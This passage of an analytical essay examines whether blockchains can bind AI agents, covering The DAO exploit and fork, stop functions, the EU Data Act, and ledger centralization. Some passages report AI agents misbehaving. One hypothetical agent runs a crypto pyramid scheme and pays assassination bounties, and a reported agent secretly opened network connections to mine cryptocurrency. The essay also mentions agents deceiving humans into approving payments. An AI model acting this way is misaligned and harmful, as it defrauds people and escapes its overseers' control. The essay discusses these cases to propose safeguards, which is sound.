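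This is little comfort if the stronger side can keep up the threat indefinitely with little effort. Like the self-sufficient AI in Mohseni's model, a machine that could produce 120 by itself with what it had seized would not need the human. People would therefore do best to settle the terms while the two sides are still roughly equal, and to make them impossible to change later. A blockchain seems well suited to this, provided the machines still need the ledger once they become strong. This is probably the best argument for permanent rules, but Ethereum's users discovered in 2016 that permanence can have serious drawbacks.

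### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers or a board. In the spring of 2016, people used ether to buy its tokens, and the tokens gave them votes on the projects it would finance. The fund quickly raised $160 million, according to Kolber in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*. That was about a seventh of all the ether in existence.

The fund's designers had worried that a majority might vote to take the minority's money, so they let any token holder split off and take her share into a new fund with the same code. On 17 June 2016, an attacker drained more than $50 million by exploiting a reentrancy flaw in this exit. The code moved a departing holder's ether and sent her a small payment before it cancelled her tokens. The attacker received the payment through a contract that immediately requested the split again, while the tokens still counted. Someone entitled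 to 100 ether could move 3,000 by making thirty requests.

The attacker could not spend the money yet because it was in a new fund that had inherited The DAO's rules, including a delay of about four weeks before anyone could withdraw. Buterin noted in his 2016 essay that a rescue was possible only because of such delays.

No central authority could recover the money. Developers first suggested that miners refuse all transactions from the affected funds, but dropped this plan when researchers showed that anyone could use it to overload the network cheaply. They then proposed a fork that would move the ether to a new contract, from which The DAO's token holders could collect their shares. In an informal poll that weighted votes by the amount of ether held, about 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Most miners adopted the new rules on 20 July. A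 minority carried on with the old ledger, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

Some users thought the fork was the real wrong. Kolber reports that they argued the alleged hacker had only withdrawn money on terms the investors had accepted in the form of code. The DAO's published terms supported them, because they gave the code precedence over any description of it. If a majority can reverse any outcome it dislikes, each party also has to trust the majority, and the code loses much of its purpose.

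Many judges would probably disagree, because the law often refuses to let someone profit from another person's obvious mistake. And if everything the system permits is legitimate, then the fork was legitimate too, because Ethereum's design lets anyone run different software and follow a different ledger. To condemn the fork, the purists have to appeal to a principle outside the code, such as keeping promises, and the investors can then appeal to outside principles too.

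The fork gave dissenters a better way to leave than most countries do. Everyone's balance existed on both ledgers afterwards, so people who rejected the change kept all their ether under the old rules, though it was worth much less there. The fork did worse on consent and amendment. No written procedure determined who could approve it or how large a majority it needed, and it changed a ledger used by many people who had never invested in the fund. Some of the people who decided had their own money at stake, and Locke thought that people need a government largely because they are poor judges in their own cases.

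An AI agent that made a fortune through an unexpected reading of a contract would depend on the same kind of decision. The people who ran the ledger would judge whether its gain was fair, and some of them might have lost money to it.

### Control that is hard to take back

Kolber, a law professor, uses The DAO to illustrate "artificial responsibility", his term for machines' ability to control important matters when humans have little opportunity to veto their decisions or take back control. He distinguishes this from intelligence. A simple program can do great harm if nobody can stop it, while a brilliant machine that controls nothing is a threat mainly if it can manipulate people. Bitcoin is not intelligent, yet it moves billions of dollars with nobody in charge.

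Kolber imagines a DAO-run hotel that locks guests out of their rooms, and DAO cars that drive off bridges. Such failures are hard to stop partly because many blockchain users refuse on principle to take back control, even when they could.

His concept points to a drawback of the whole proposal. To restrain its AI agent, the charity hands control of $2 million to a contract, which is then another machine that people cannot easily overrule. This may be worthwhile while the contract's powers are narrow, because a program that can only delay and cancel payments is less dangerous than an agent that can order any payment. It becomes less worthwhile as people hand over larger decisions, such as who may use a hotel room or a power supply.

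Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, consider what capable agents could do with programs that nobody can stop. They single out four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government can halt a transaction or freeze an account.
- Immutability: nobody can reverse a payment or delete a contract.
- Pseudonymity: accounts belong to keys and carry no names.
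- Trustless transactions: strangers can trade safely because the code guarantees payment.

In Marino and Juels's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings of cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They use the example to explain three ways in which blockchains could make AI more harmful. The first is autonomy, which means that people may be unable to remove the scheme, and it could go on taking victims' money long after the agent has shut down. Another is anonymity, which means that investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an AI created it, so nobody can judge how common such schemes are.

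Because the contract automatically guarantees payment, the agent can hire helpers who would never trust it. In the example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then offers a bounty for killing them. Claim 1 would apply to this agent and its assassin as much as to the historian.

The example is hypothetical, but Marino and Juels also cite a real case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

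Marino and Juels acknowledge that real blockchains do not fully have the four properties. An exchange can identify a customer who turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and users have rolled back Ethereum at least once. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens, so the historian's 50 dollars in escrow may depend on a company that is not a party to her contract. Criminals can avoid many of these controls by choosing lax exchanges or using mixing services that hide where money came from. Critics might say that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels answer that agents can work at a much larger scale and may pursue money as a step towards goals that nobody gave them.

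Marino and Juels recommend that before an agent has a wallet, developers test whether it tends to create scams or hide its transactions. Developers should also test agents that have no wallet, because an agent may learn to use a blockchain unaided. Wallets could limit spending or require a human signature. Exchanges could watch for signs of machine activity, and some platforms could demand biometric proof that a person approved an unusual payment, though an agent might deceive that person into approving it. Marino and Juels also recommend research into reversible transactions and kill switches, functions that shut down a contract.

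A kill switch works only if the contract contains one, and an agent that intends to defraud people will leave it out. Kill switches are therefore most useful against mistakes by agents and developers who mean well. The authorities would have to rely on exchanges and stablecoin issuers to act against the pyramid scheme.

### Upgrades, delays and guardians

If nobody can change the rules, the stronger side stays bound by them, but mistakes can't be fixed. Giving a person or group the power to change the rules allows repairs, but both sides then have to trust whoever holds that power.

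For a single job, it hardly matters whether the rules can be changed. If the historian's escrow contract has a flaw, she may lose 50 dollars, and she can use a corrected contract next time. A long agreement could work similarly if the parties had to renew it every year. But whoever was stronger at renewal could then demand better terms. Permanent rules are attractive because they prevent this.

Reijers, Wuisman and Mannan describe rules in layers, where one layer sets out how to change another and may also cover changes to itself, as in a constitution. On a blockchain, the code at an address normally stays fixed, but programmers can get around this by splitting a contract in two. A small program called a proxy holds the money and has the address that everyone uses, while a separate contract contains the rules the proxy follows. To amend the rules, the holder of a special key points the proxy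 to a different contract.

The historian then has to know both the current rules and who holds that key. A mathematical proof that the current code is correct does not cover its replacement. The key is also worth stealing. In the Bybit theft, staff mistakenly signed an order that replaced the program behind the company's wallet with one the attackers had written.

A delay makes this power less dangerous. If new code takes effect 30 days after it is announced, parties who dislike it can withdraw first. The right to leave partly makes up for having no say in the change. The notice period has to be longer than any lock on the parties' money, because an agent whose stake is locked for 60 days cannot escape a change that takes effect in 30. Delays are a problem when the new code repairs a flaw, because the announcement shows thieves where to look, and an AI model can search a contract for flaws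 at a cost of about a dollar.

Some contracts therefore also have guardians. Like Buterin's curators, they can pause a contract immediately but do little else. Suppose a contract has five guardians, a thief has a 5% chance of controlling any one guardian's key, and each guardian has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Guardians who have to agree | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Chance that too few guardians are reachable |
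|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A temporary pause does limited harm, so one or two guardians might be enough to order it. Everyone could lose everything if the code is replaced, so that should require more guardians and a delay. The figures, like those for the charity's checkers, are valid only if each person's judgment is independent, but at Bybit one falsified web page misled everyone who had to sign.

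A permanent stop can do more damage than the flaw it guards against. In November 2017, a user, apparently by accident, took control of a shared program and triggered its self-destruct function. Hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity relied on that program, and about 514,000 ether, then worth over $150 million, became inaccessible. A proposal to restore the money failed the following year, although Ethereum's users had earlier reversed a theft from investors in a risky fund. Without a written procedure, victims cannot know in advance whether the community will reverse their losses.

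A safer design freezes the contract for a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, and then lets it resume unless the parties have amended it. It also leaves the money where it is, because if a stop triggered a refund, a historian with a friend among the guardians could take the finished index and get her 50 dollars back.

An agreement between humans and machines could let either side order such a pause but require both to approve any amendment. Like an ordinary contract, it could not be rewritten by one party alone. But the side that profits from a mistake could then block its correction. The machine's approval would also mean little if its operator held the key, which is usually possible today.

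### Courts and the EU Data Act

Courts offer published law, a hearing for both sides and a right of appeal, which guardians usually lack. But a court can only give orders to people and organisations. If someone holds a key that can stop or amend a contract, a judge can order that person to use it. If nobody holds such a key, the judge can order whoever received the money to return it, provided someone can identify them. If an AI agent has no principal, the court may have nobody to order.

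EU law already requires a way to stop some smart contracts. The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026), and its Article 36 concerns smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article covers sellers of applications that use such contracts and anyone who deploys them for others. These sellers and deployers must control access, archive the code and transactions, make it possible to end or interrupt the contract safely, and keep the code consistent with the underlying agreement. The historian's escrow for an index probably falls outside these rules, but they might cover a contract her agent uses to obtain a database.

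In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It argued that terms such as "robustness" lacked clear definitions and agreed standards, and that unclear rules for assessing compliance could burden businesses. It added that the required stop might be incompatible with public blockchains. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from June, repeated this reasoning. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), also from June, would keep the article on the grounds that deleting it would remove minimum safeguards for security and control.

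The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that they will begin talks with Parliament once it has its own position, which he expects in February. Article 36 remains law in the meantime.

The Commission's worry about public blockchains is only partly justified. A ledger that nobody can rewrite can still run a contract with a stop function, because stopping a program does not require erasing its history. The requirement for a stop function does rule out contracts that nobody controls, which some supporters of the proposal want.

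Requiring a stop also doesn't settle who should be able to use it. A data seller with sole control of the stop could halt deliveries whenever it found a better price. If the EU deletes the article, developers may still include a stop, but customers will have to check whether one exists, who controls it and what happens to their money when someone uses it.

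## Who controls the ledger, and what it adds to ordinary institutions

A stop function protects the parties to a contract, but it runs on a ledger that other people operate. If a few operators could halt or rewrite the ledger, the historian and the charity would depend on them much as customers depend on a bank. Claim 5 assumes that no one captures the system in this way.

### How many parties it would take

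The usual measure of this risk is the Nakamoto coefficient, which Srinivasan and Lee devised in 2017. It is the smallest number of parties who together could take control of a blockchain. To compute it, one ranks the parties by their shares of computing power or stake, starting with the largest, *p*₁, and adds up shares until the total passes the threshold *t* for control:

*N* = the smallest *k* for which *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ > *t*

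*Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) sets the threshold at 51%, which suits Bitcoin, because miners with more than half of the computing power can exclude transactions and reverse recent payments. Ethereum has several thresholds. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, in its official documentation, an attacker needs a third of the stake to delay finality, just over half to exclude transactions and two thirds to rewrite finalized blocks.

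Most Bitcoin miners work through pools, which combine their computing power, share the rewards and usually choose the transactions for each block. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put Foundry at 26.6% of the computing power in early October 2026, AntPool at 21.0% and F2Pool at 16.4%. The two largest pools together had just under half, so the coefficient was three. In June, D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker from a company that sells mining equipment, also gave a coefficient of three for every period from a week to a year.

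Only two groups may control more than half of Bitcoin's computing power. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, b10c (2025) explains that several smaller pools have sent their miners almost the same draft blocks as AntPool, which suggests that they pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If the same pools still belonged to AntPool's group in October 2026, the group had about 32% of the computing power and, together with Foundry, 58%. A pool with less than half can still outpace everyone else. At 40%, it has about an even chance of doing so for six blocks, and b10c estimates that AntPool's group had about that share in 2023 and early 2024.

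Counting is harder on Ethereum, because much of the stake belongs to customers of staking services. The largest service, Lido, collects ether from many owners and spreads it over many operators. In January 2026, The Block's *Ethereum staking sees institutional return as validator exit queue collapses* listed Lido with 22.1% of the stake, the exchange Binance with 9.2%, the staking service Ether.fi with 6.1% and the exchange Coinbase with 5.1%. By those figures, Lido, Binance and Ether.fi together accounted for more than a third. But Coinbase put its own share at 12.2% for the first quarter, according to ChainCatcher's *In Q1, Coinbase staked 4.5 million ETH* (2026). The lower figure may include only the validators that outsiders can link to the company. If Coinbase's figure is right, Coinbase and Lido alone accounted for more than a third.

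Will Shannon, who manages Lido's relations with operators, objects to counting it as one party. He says in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that 700 operators run its validators, although 34 professional ones handle about 88% of the work. He considers Coinbase, Kraken and Binance more dangerous because they together hold around 30% of the stake and mostly run their validators in-house. Shannon has an obvious interest in this view, but the difference in who runs the validators is real. If Lido's operators count separately, the three exchanges would need a fourth party to hold more than a third of the stake.

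| Form of control | How the parties are counted | Fewest parties | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin: outpace all other miners | By the name each pool puts on its blocks | 3 | 64% |
| Bitcoin: outpace all other miners | AntPool and its presumed partners as one | 2 | 58% |
| Ethereum: delay finality | By public labels | 3 | 37% |
| Ethereum: delay finality | With Coinbase's own figure | 2 | 34% |
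| Ethereum: delay finality | Lido's operators separately | 4 | About 36% |

The shares for Ethereum come from different months of 2026, so the totals are approximate. *A Detailed Comparative Analysis of Blockchain Consensus Mechanisms* (2025) also put the coefficient at two to three for both networks.

A newcomer would find it much harder to buy such a position. Validators had staked 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026, or 35.9% of the supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). A newcomer would have to add 21.9 million ether to hold a third of the enlarged total, and 87.6 million to hold two thirds. Only about 78 million were unstaked, so reaching two thirds would require acquiring ether that others had already staked. Ethereum also admits at most 256 ether of new stake every 6.4 minutes, so staking even 21.9 million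 would take more than a year. An attacker would do better to hack, bribe or coerce the existing operators.

### Software, servers and stablecoins

The coefficient can also make a network look safer than it is. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) criticises it for measuring concentration only within an assumed architecture. For example, two validators with different owners count as independent even if they run the same program and would fail together.

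Each Ethereum validator relies on two programs, called clients, one to execute transactions and one to take part in consensus. Competing teams write versions of both. In October 2025, according to Ethereum's page *Client diversity*, Geth had 41% and Nethermind 38% of the execution side, while Lighthouse had 43% and Prysm 31% of the consensus side. A serious bug in a client used by more than a third of the network can stop blocks from becoming final, so a mistake by the team behind Geth, Nethermind or Lighthouse could be enough. A bug in a client used by more than two thirds can finalize an invalid chain.

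In May 2023, Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks, the second time for nearly an hour, because Prysm and some other clients could not handle a flood of outdated votes. In December 2025, another Prysm bug cut participation to 75%, but finality continued because that was still above the required two thirds. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, written by Prysm's own developers, credits the variety of clients for this. It adds that Lighthouse may since have exceeded 56% of the network, which would leave less protection against a Lighthouse bug.

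A client's developers have less direct power than a mining pool because they cannot make operators install a new version. They have more power in practice if operators install updates without examining them, as most people do.

Many of the computers are also in the same few countries. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (2025) cites a 2018 survey that found 43.2% of Ethereum's nodes in the United States. In December 2025, the United States and Germany were still the dominant locations. Competing operators may be bound by the same court order or be affected by a power failure at the same data centre. Coinbase reduces the second risk by running its validators in Germany, Hong Kong, Ireland, Japan and Singapore, but as an American company it still has to obey American law.

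For the historian's 50 dollars, the stablecoin's issuer matters more than any validator because it can freeze tokens. In August 2022, Circle froze some USDC tokens at addresses the US Treasury had sanctioned. This power can help theft victims as well as sanctions enforcers, but the issuer can use it without anyone else's agreement.

An issuer also has unusual influence over forks. After a split, the historian's tokens would exist on both ledgers, but the issuer holds only one real dollar for each original token and can honour only one copy. People with large sums in stablecoins would have a strong reason to follow the ledger the issuer recognised, so users trying to escape a captured chain by forking would need the issuer's cooperation.

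### Votes and the model that carries them out

Many services that run on a ledger belong to DAOs, whose members usually vote in proportion to their tokens. The blockchain data company Chainalysis examined ten large DAOs in 2022 and found that in several, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, studied 21 DAOs and also found voting rights highly concentrated.

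Such figures can overstate how concentrated control is, since one large address may belong to an exchange or a delegate acting for thousands of people. They can also understate it when turnout is low. In the poll on The DAO's rescue, holders of only about 5% of all ether voted. At that turnout, someone with slightly more than 2.5% of the tokens can outvote all other voters combined.

A fair vote may still have little effect if an AI system carries out the result. Catalini, Crowley and colleagues raised this objection in April 2026 in *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, written for the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. The criticism therefore comes from people who would profit if the technology succeeded.

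Catalini and colleagues argue that whoever controls the model controls the outcome. Suppose the charity's tenants vote on-chain to repair leaking roofs first, and an AI agent ranks the possible jobs and orders the work. A month later, the model's provider releases an update that gives more weight to cheap, quick jobs. The money now goes to painting stairwells, even though the ledger still shows the tenants' decision and nobody has changed the contract.

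The contract can prevent some of this. If it pays only for work that an inspector has certified as a roof repair, the new version cannot spend the money on paint. The vote binds the agent only through such conditions, and the company controls the agent's other decisions, such as which roof to repair first.

Catalini and colleagues also consider AI delegates that would read long proposals and vote as their owners would wish, which could help people who don't have time to read the proposals themselves. But if delegates built on one company's model cast 60% of the votes, that company could decide every majority vote without owning any tokens.

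They want guarantees about how developers trained the model, what instructions a particular agent has, what it did, and whether the provider can change it after deployment. The proofs described under claim 2 can show that a model with the same fingerprint is still running, which would reveal an unannounced update. The proofs cannot show that the original training served the tenants. A DAO could also run an openly available model on its own servers, so no outside company could alter it. The members would have to pay for the servers and agree on upgrades, and whoever administered the servers would gain some of the power the company had lost.

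### Compared with one company's database

Supporters can reply that several large operators are still harder to capture than one company. A company's database has a coefficient of one, and the company can do far more with its control than Ethereum's operators can. It can change a customer's balance, perhaps without her noticing, while even validators with most of the stake cannot spend the historian's money without her signature.

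Three operators who blocked finality would also have trouble sustaining the block. Ethereum gradually takes ether from validators that fail to vote with the rest, until they hold less than a third of the stake and finality resumes. A group with 34% could do something worse by voting for two conflicting histories. If the honest validators split evenly, each history would receive 34% + 33% = 67% of the stake, and both would become final. The group would lose its entire stake, and Ethereum's users would have to agree on which history to keep.

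Bitcoin's pools depend on miners who can leave. When one pool passed half of the network's computing power in 2014, protests pushed it back below half within weeks, and no attack took place, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* (2026). A newer protocol, Stratum V2, lets miners choose the transactions in their blocks. Seven organisations, including Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool, joined its working group in May 2026, but joining does not mean they have handed that choice to miners.

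These are good reasons to prefer a public ledger to a single untrustworthy company, but they are weaker if one government can give orders to most of the large operators, or if users are slow to react. Ethereum's documentation describes people as the last defence against validators who finalize a dishonest chain. Users could adopt a fork that expelled the attackers and destroyed their stake, but only if they were able to govern themselves as a group. Agreement would be hard to reach because some honest people would lose money and others would have profited from the dishonest chain.

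### Lehdonvirta's paradox

That dependence is the basis of an older objection. *The blockchain paradox* (Lehdonvirta, 2016) begins with two traders who cannot rely on each other's promises. Societies usually solve this problem by having a third party, such as a court or a bank, enforce the deal, but the enforcer may abuse its position. Customers can protect themselves by switching to a competitor or by making the enforcer accountable, as the banks that jointly own the payment network SWIFT do by electing its board.

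A blockchain replaces the enforcer with a network of computers, but Lehdonvirta points out that people still write the rules the computers enforce. Bitcoin's developers and the heads of its mining pools had great influence and no formal procedure. When they disagreed about how large blocks should be, the factions argued on social media. Competition offers little help, because everyone wants to be on the network that everyone else uses, and people on the losing side of a fork may find their assets worthless.

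The remaining option is to make the rule-makers accountable, for example by electing a board, publishing procedures and settling disputes properly. But members would then trust the board to make the rules, so they could also trust it to run an ordinary database, which is faster and cheaper. Lehdonvirta calls this the governance paradox of blockchains: "once you master it, you no longer need it."

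The argument works well against ledgers on which the same organisation makes and enforces the rules, such as Lehdonvirta's example of RSCoin, which a central bank would govern. It works less well where the two powers are separate. The charity's members might trust a board to propose a new spending limit in public, with 30 days' notice, but not want it to be able to alter individual payments at night. They would be able to see a bad rule that affected them, but might not notice an official bending a good rule for a friend.

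Ordinary institutions can separate these powers too. Legislatures make laws that courts apply, and a company's board can set rules for a database that one outside firm runs and another audits. A ledger has an advantage when the members can agree on rules but not on who should apply them.

### When a blockchain is useful

The computer scientists Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais devised a test for such cases. Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, puts their flowchart into words:

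1. Does the task require stored data? If not, it needs no blockchain.
2. Will more than one party write to the record? If not, it needs no blockchain.
3. Can the parties use a trusted third party that is always online? If so, they need no blockchain.
4. Are all the writers known? If not, a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's may be useful.
5. If the writers are known, do they all trust each other? If so, they need no blockchain.
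6. If they do not, does the public have to be able to verify the record? If so, a ledger with approved writers that everyone can read may be suitable. Otherwise the ledger can be private.

Gerard, a critic of blockchains, finds most of the test plausible but too favourable to the technology. The blogger dshr (2018) points out that an open ledger is justified only when there are several writers, some of them unknown, and no trusted third party. Wüst and Gervais also applied the test to tracking goods through a supply chain. Someone has to vouch that the goods match the record, and dshr argues that a blockchain is pointless once the parties trust that person.

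The historian's job probably fails the third question, because a freelance website could hold her 50 dollars and release the money when she accepts the index. The charity also fails it if its bank can require several approvals for a large payment and delay it for 48 hours. Swan's future population passes because its members would be numerous and often unknown, and humans and machines might not accept the same third party.

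The answer to the third question depends on who the other party is and how much money is involved. A freelance website may be open to the historian but closed to an agent that has no owner and no bank account. It may also be trustworthy for 50 dollars but not for 50 million. Two people can therefore apply the test to the same job and get different answers if they have different parties in mind.

### Four jobs and four tools

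The people in these examples want to pay an AI agent, identify it, record what it does and stop it if necessary. The table compares a public ledger with three older tools. An escrow agent here is a person or company that holds money until both sides have done their part. A signed public log is a list of entries that one organisation publishes and others copy.

| Job | Public ledger | Court-backed contract | Escrow agent | Signed public log |
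|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the agent | Releases money by code | Lets a judge order payment later | Releases money by judgement | Moves no money |
| Identify it | Ties acts to a key | Names a legal person | Checks a customer's papers | Ties acts to a key |
| Record its acts | Very hard to rewrite | Relies on the parties' records | Keeps private records | Reveals any rewriting |
| Stop it | Can withhold money | Lets a judge give orders to its operator | Can withhold money | Can alert people |

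For payment, the ledger is quickest when code can check the condition, as with a mathematical proof. An escrow agent is better when someone has to use discretion. If the index is two days late and the historian does not mind, the agent will wait. In SCL's *Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2018), Levy gives a harsher example of automatic enforcement. Some American lenders fitted cars with devices that disable the engine as soon as a borrower falls behind. Poor borrowers had relied on the time and expense of going to court to give them a few weeks to find the money. Levy thinks a stock trade suits a smart contract better than a personal service does.

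A human escrow agent's fee may be too high for a 50-dollar job, and he could steal the money. The ledger is cheaper but not free. EconoTimes reports an average fee of $0.45 for four common kinds of transaction on Ethereum in the third quarter of 2026, down from $1.35 a year earlier. A $0.45 fee is about 1% of the price of the index, but it is far too much for an agent that buys one web page at a time. Newer payment systems charge much less. Catalini and colleagues cite fees as low as $0.003 on a marketplace that the payment companies Stripe and Tempo set up for AI agents.

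Identity depends mostly on who vouches for the key, and a signed credential needs no blockchain. A public ledger lets strangers easily check whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential, but a public log can do that too. If the owner loses her key, a court can still recognise her as the owner, but she can't prove who she is on a ledger that has no recovery procedure.

The log is most useful for keeping records. Websites have used public logs this way for years, in a system called certificate transparency. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a specialised company, and a careless company might issue a certificate in a bank's name to a thief. The companies therefore have to enter their certificates in public logs that are designed only to grow. Independent auditors keep copies and store signed hashes of the logs. If someone later removes an entry, the log no longer matches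 those hashes.

*Blockchains and Hierarchy in the Forest*, an essay on technology for cooperating AI agents, applies the idea to money. The world's card networks handle about 25,000 payments a second. At 1,000 bytes each, that is 25 megabytes a second, which an ordinary laptop could process. Ten servers in different regions would cost less than a million dollars a year, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a cent per payment. If an operator refused an entry, users could send it to several intermediaries that keep their own logs. Those logs would expose the refusal, and a substitute could take over.

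A blockchain is meant to prevent cheating, whereas the log usually only lets auditors detect it afterwards, when a stolen payment may already be gone. The essay's remedy is to treat a payment as complete only when several auditors have confirmed receiving the entry. This is a small step towards consensus, but it relies on a short list of known auditors instead of thousands of validators.

Some people want agents themselves to produce such records. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) describes the Advanced AI Society, which is developing a standard called "proof of control". Under this standard, an agent would have to prove that it had permission for an action, and it could not falsify its own log. The group's leader, Tricia Wang, does not think people should simply trust AI companies to watch their own agents, or trust an outside evaluator to do it. Several of the group's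 members come from the blockchain industry, but its advisers include the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the Linux Foundation hosts the first version of the standard.

Wang's worry is a reason to keep many independent copies of the record, which both a ledger and a signed log provide. The ledger is preferable if the AI company might put pressure on everyone who runs the log. Both depend on the agent's software to report its actions, so an action the agent takes outside the monitored system leaves no entry.

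Only whoever runs the server can switch off a running model, so none of the four tools can do it. If that person is unknown or lives in a country that ignores court orders, cutting off the agent's money through the ledger may be the only tool that still has any effect, provided the agent needs that money.

### Parties under no common authority

The case for a ledger is strongest when the parties share no court, bank or log operator. Suppose AI laboratories in two rival countries agree not to train models above a certain size without notifying each other. A signed log would be enough if they only needed to record the notices, because each laboratory could keep a copy and neither could later deny a notice that both had signed.

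Now suppose that each laboratory also puts up a billion dollars, which it will lose if inspectors find that it has broken the agreement. Neither laboratory would leave the money with a bank in the other's country, because the government there could seize it, and a neutral bank might give in to pressure. A smart contract could hold both deposits and pay out when, say, four of five inspectors from different countries signed a finding. Neither side would need to trust the other's institutions to hold the money, although both would have to trust the inspectors.

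*Blockchains and Hierarchy in the Forest* expects AI agents to prefer cheaper systems for most purposes, but accepts that a highly decentralised ledger is justified against an extremely powerful adversary such as a government. The concentration figures matter most in this case, because a government that could give orders to a few large operators might block the transaction that releases the deposit. If the deposits were in a stablecoin, the government could simply order the issuer to freeze them. The laboratories would need to use an asset that no company can freeze, and accept that its value might change sharply while the agreement was in force.

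An AI agent without a legal principal is in a similar position. It cannot sue a client, and an escrow company would not know whom it was dealing with. Catalini and colleagues point out that a payment company has difficulty accepting even a seller with no website and no legal entity, because the company takes on the seller's risk. A signed log could prove that the agent had delivered its work, but no institution would have to act on it. On a ledger, the agent can receive 50 dollars and spend the money on its next job, as long as it controls its own key.

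Lawmakers could remove this advantage by giving such agents the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, which would let clients sue the agents in return. Until then, if an agent cheats a client, she can recover only what the contract has locked up, unless she can find a person who controls the agent's key.
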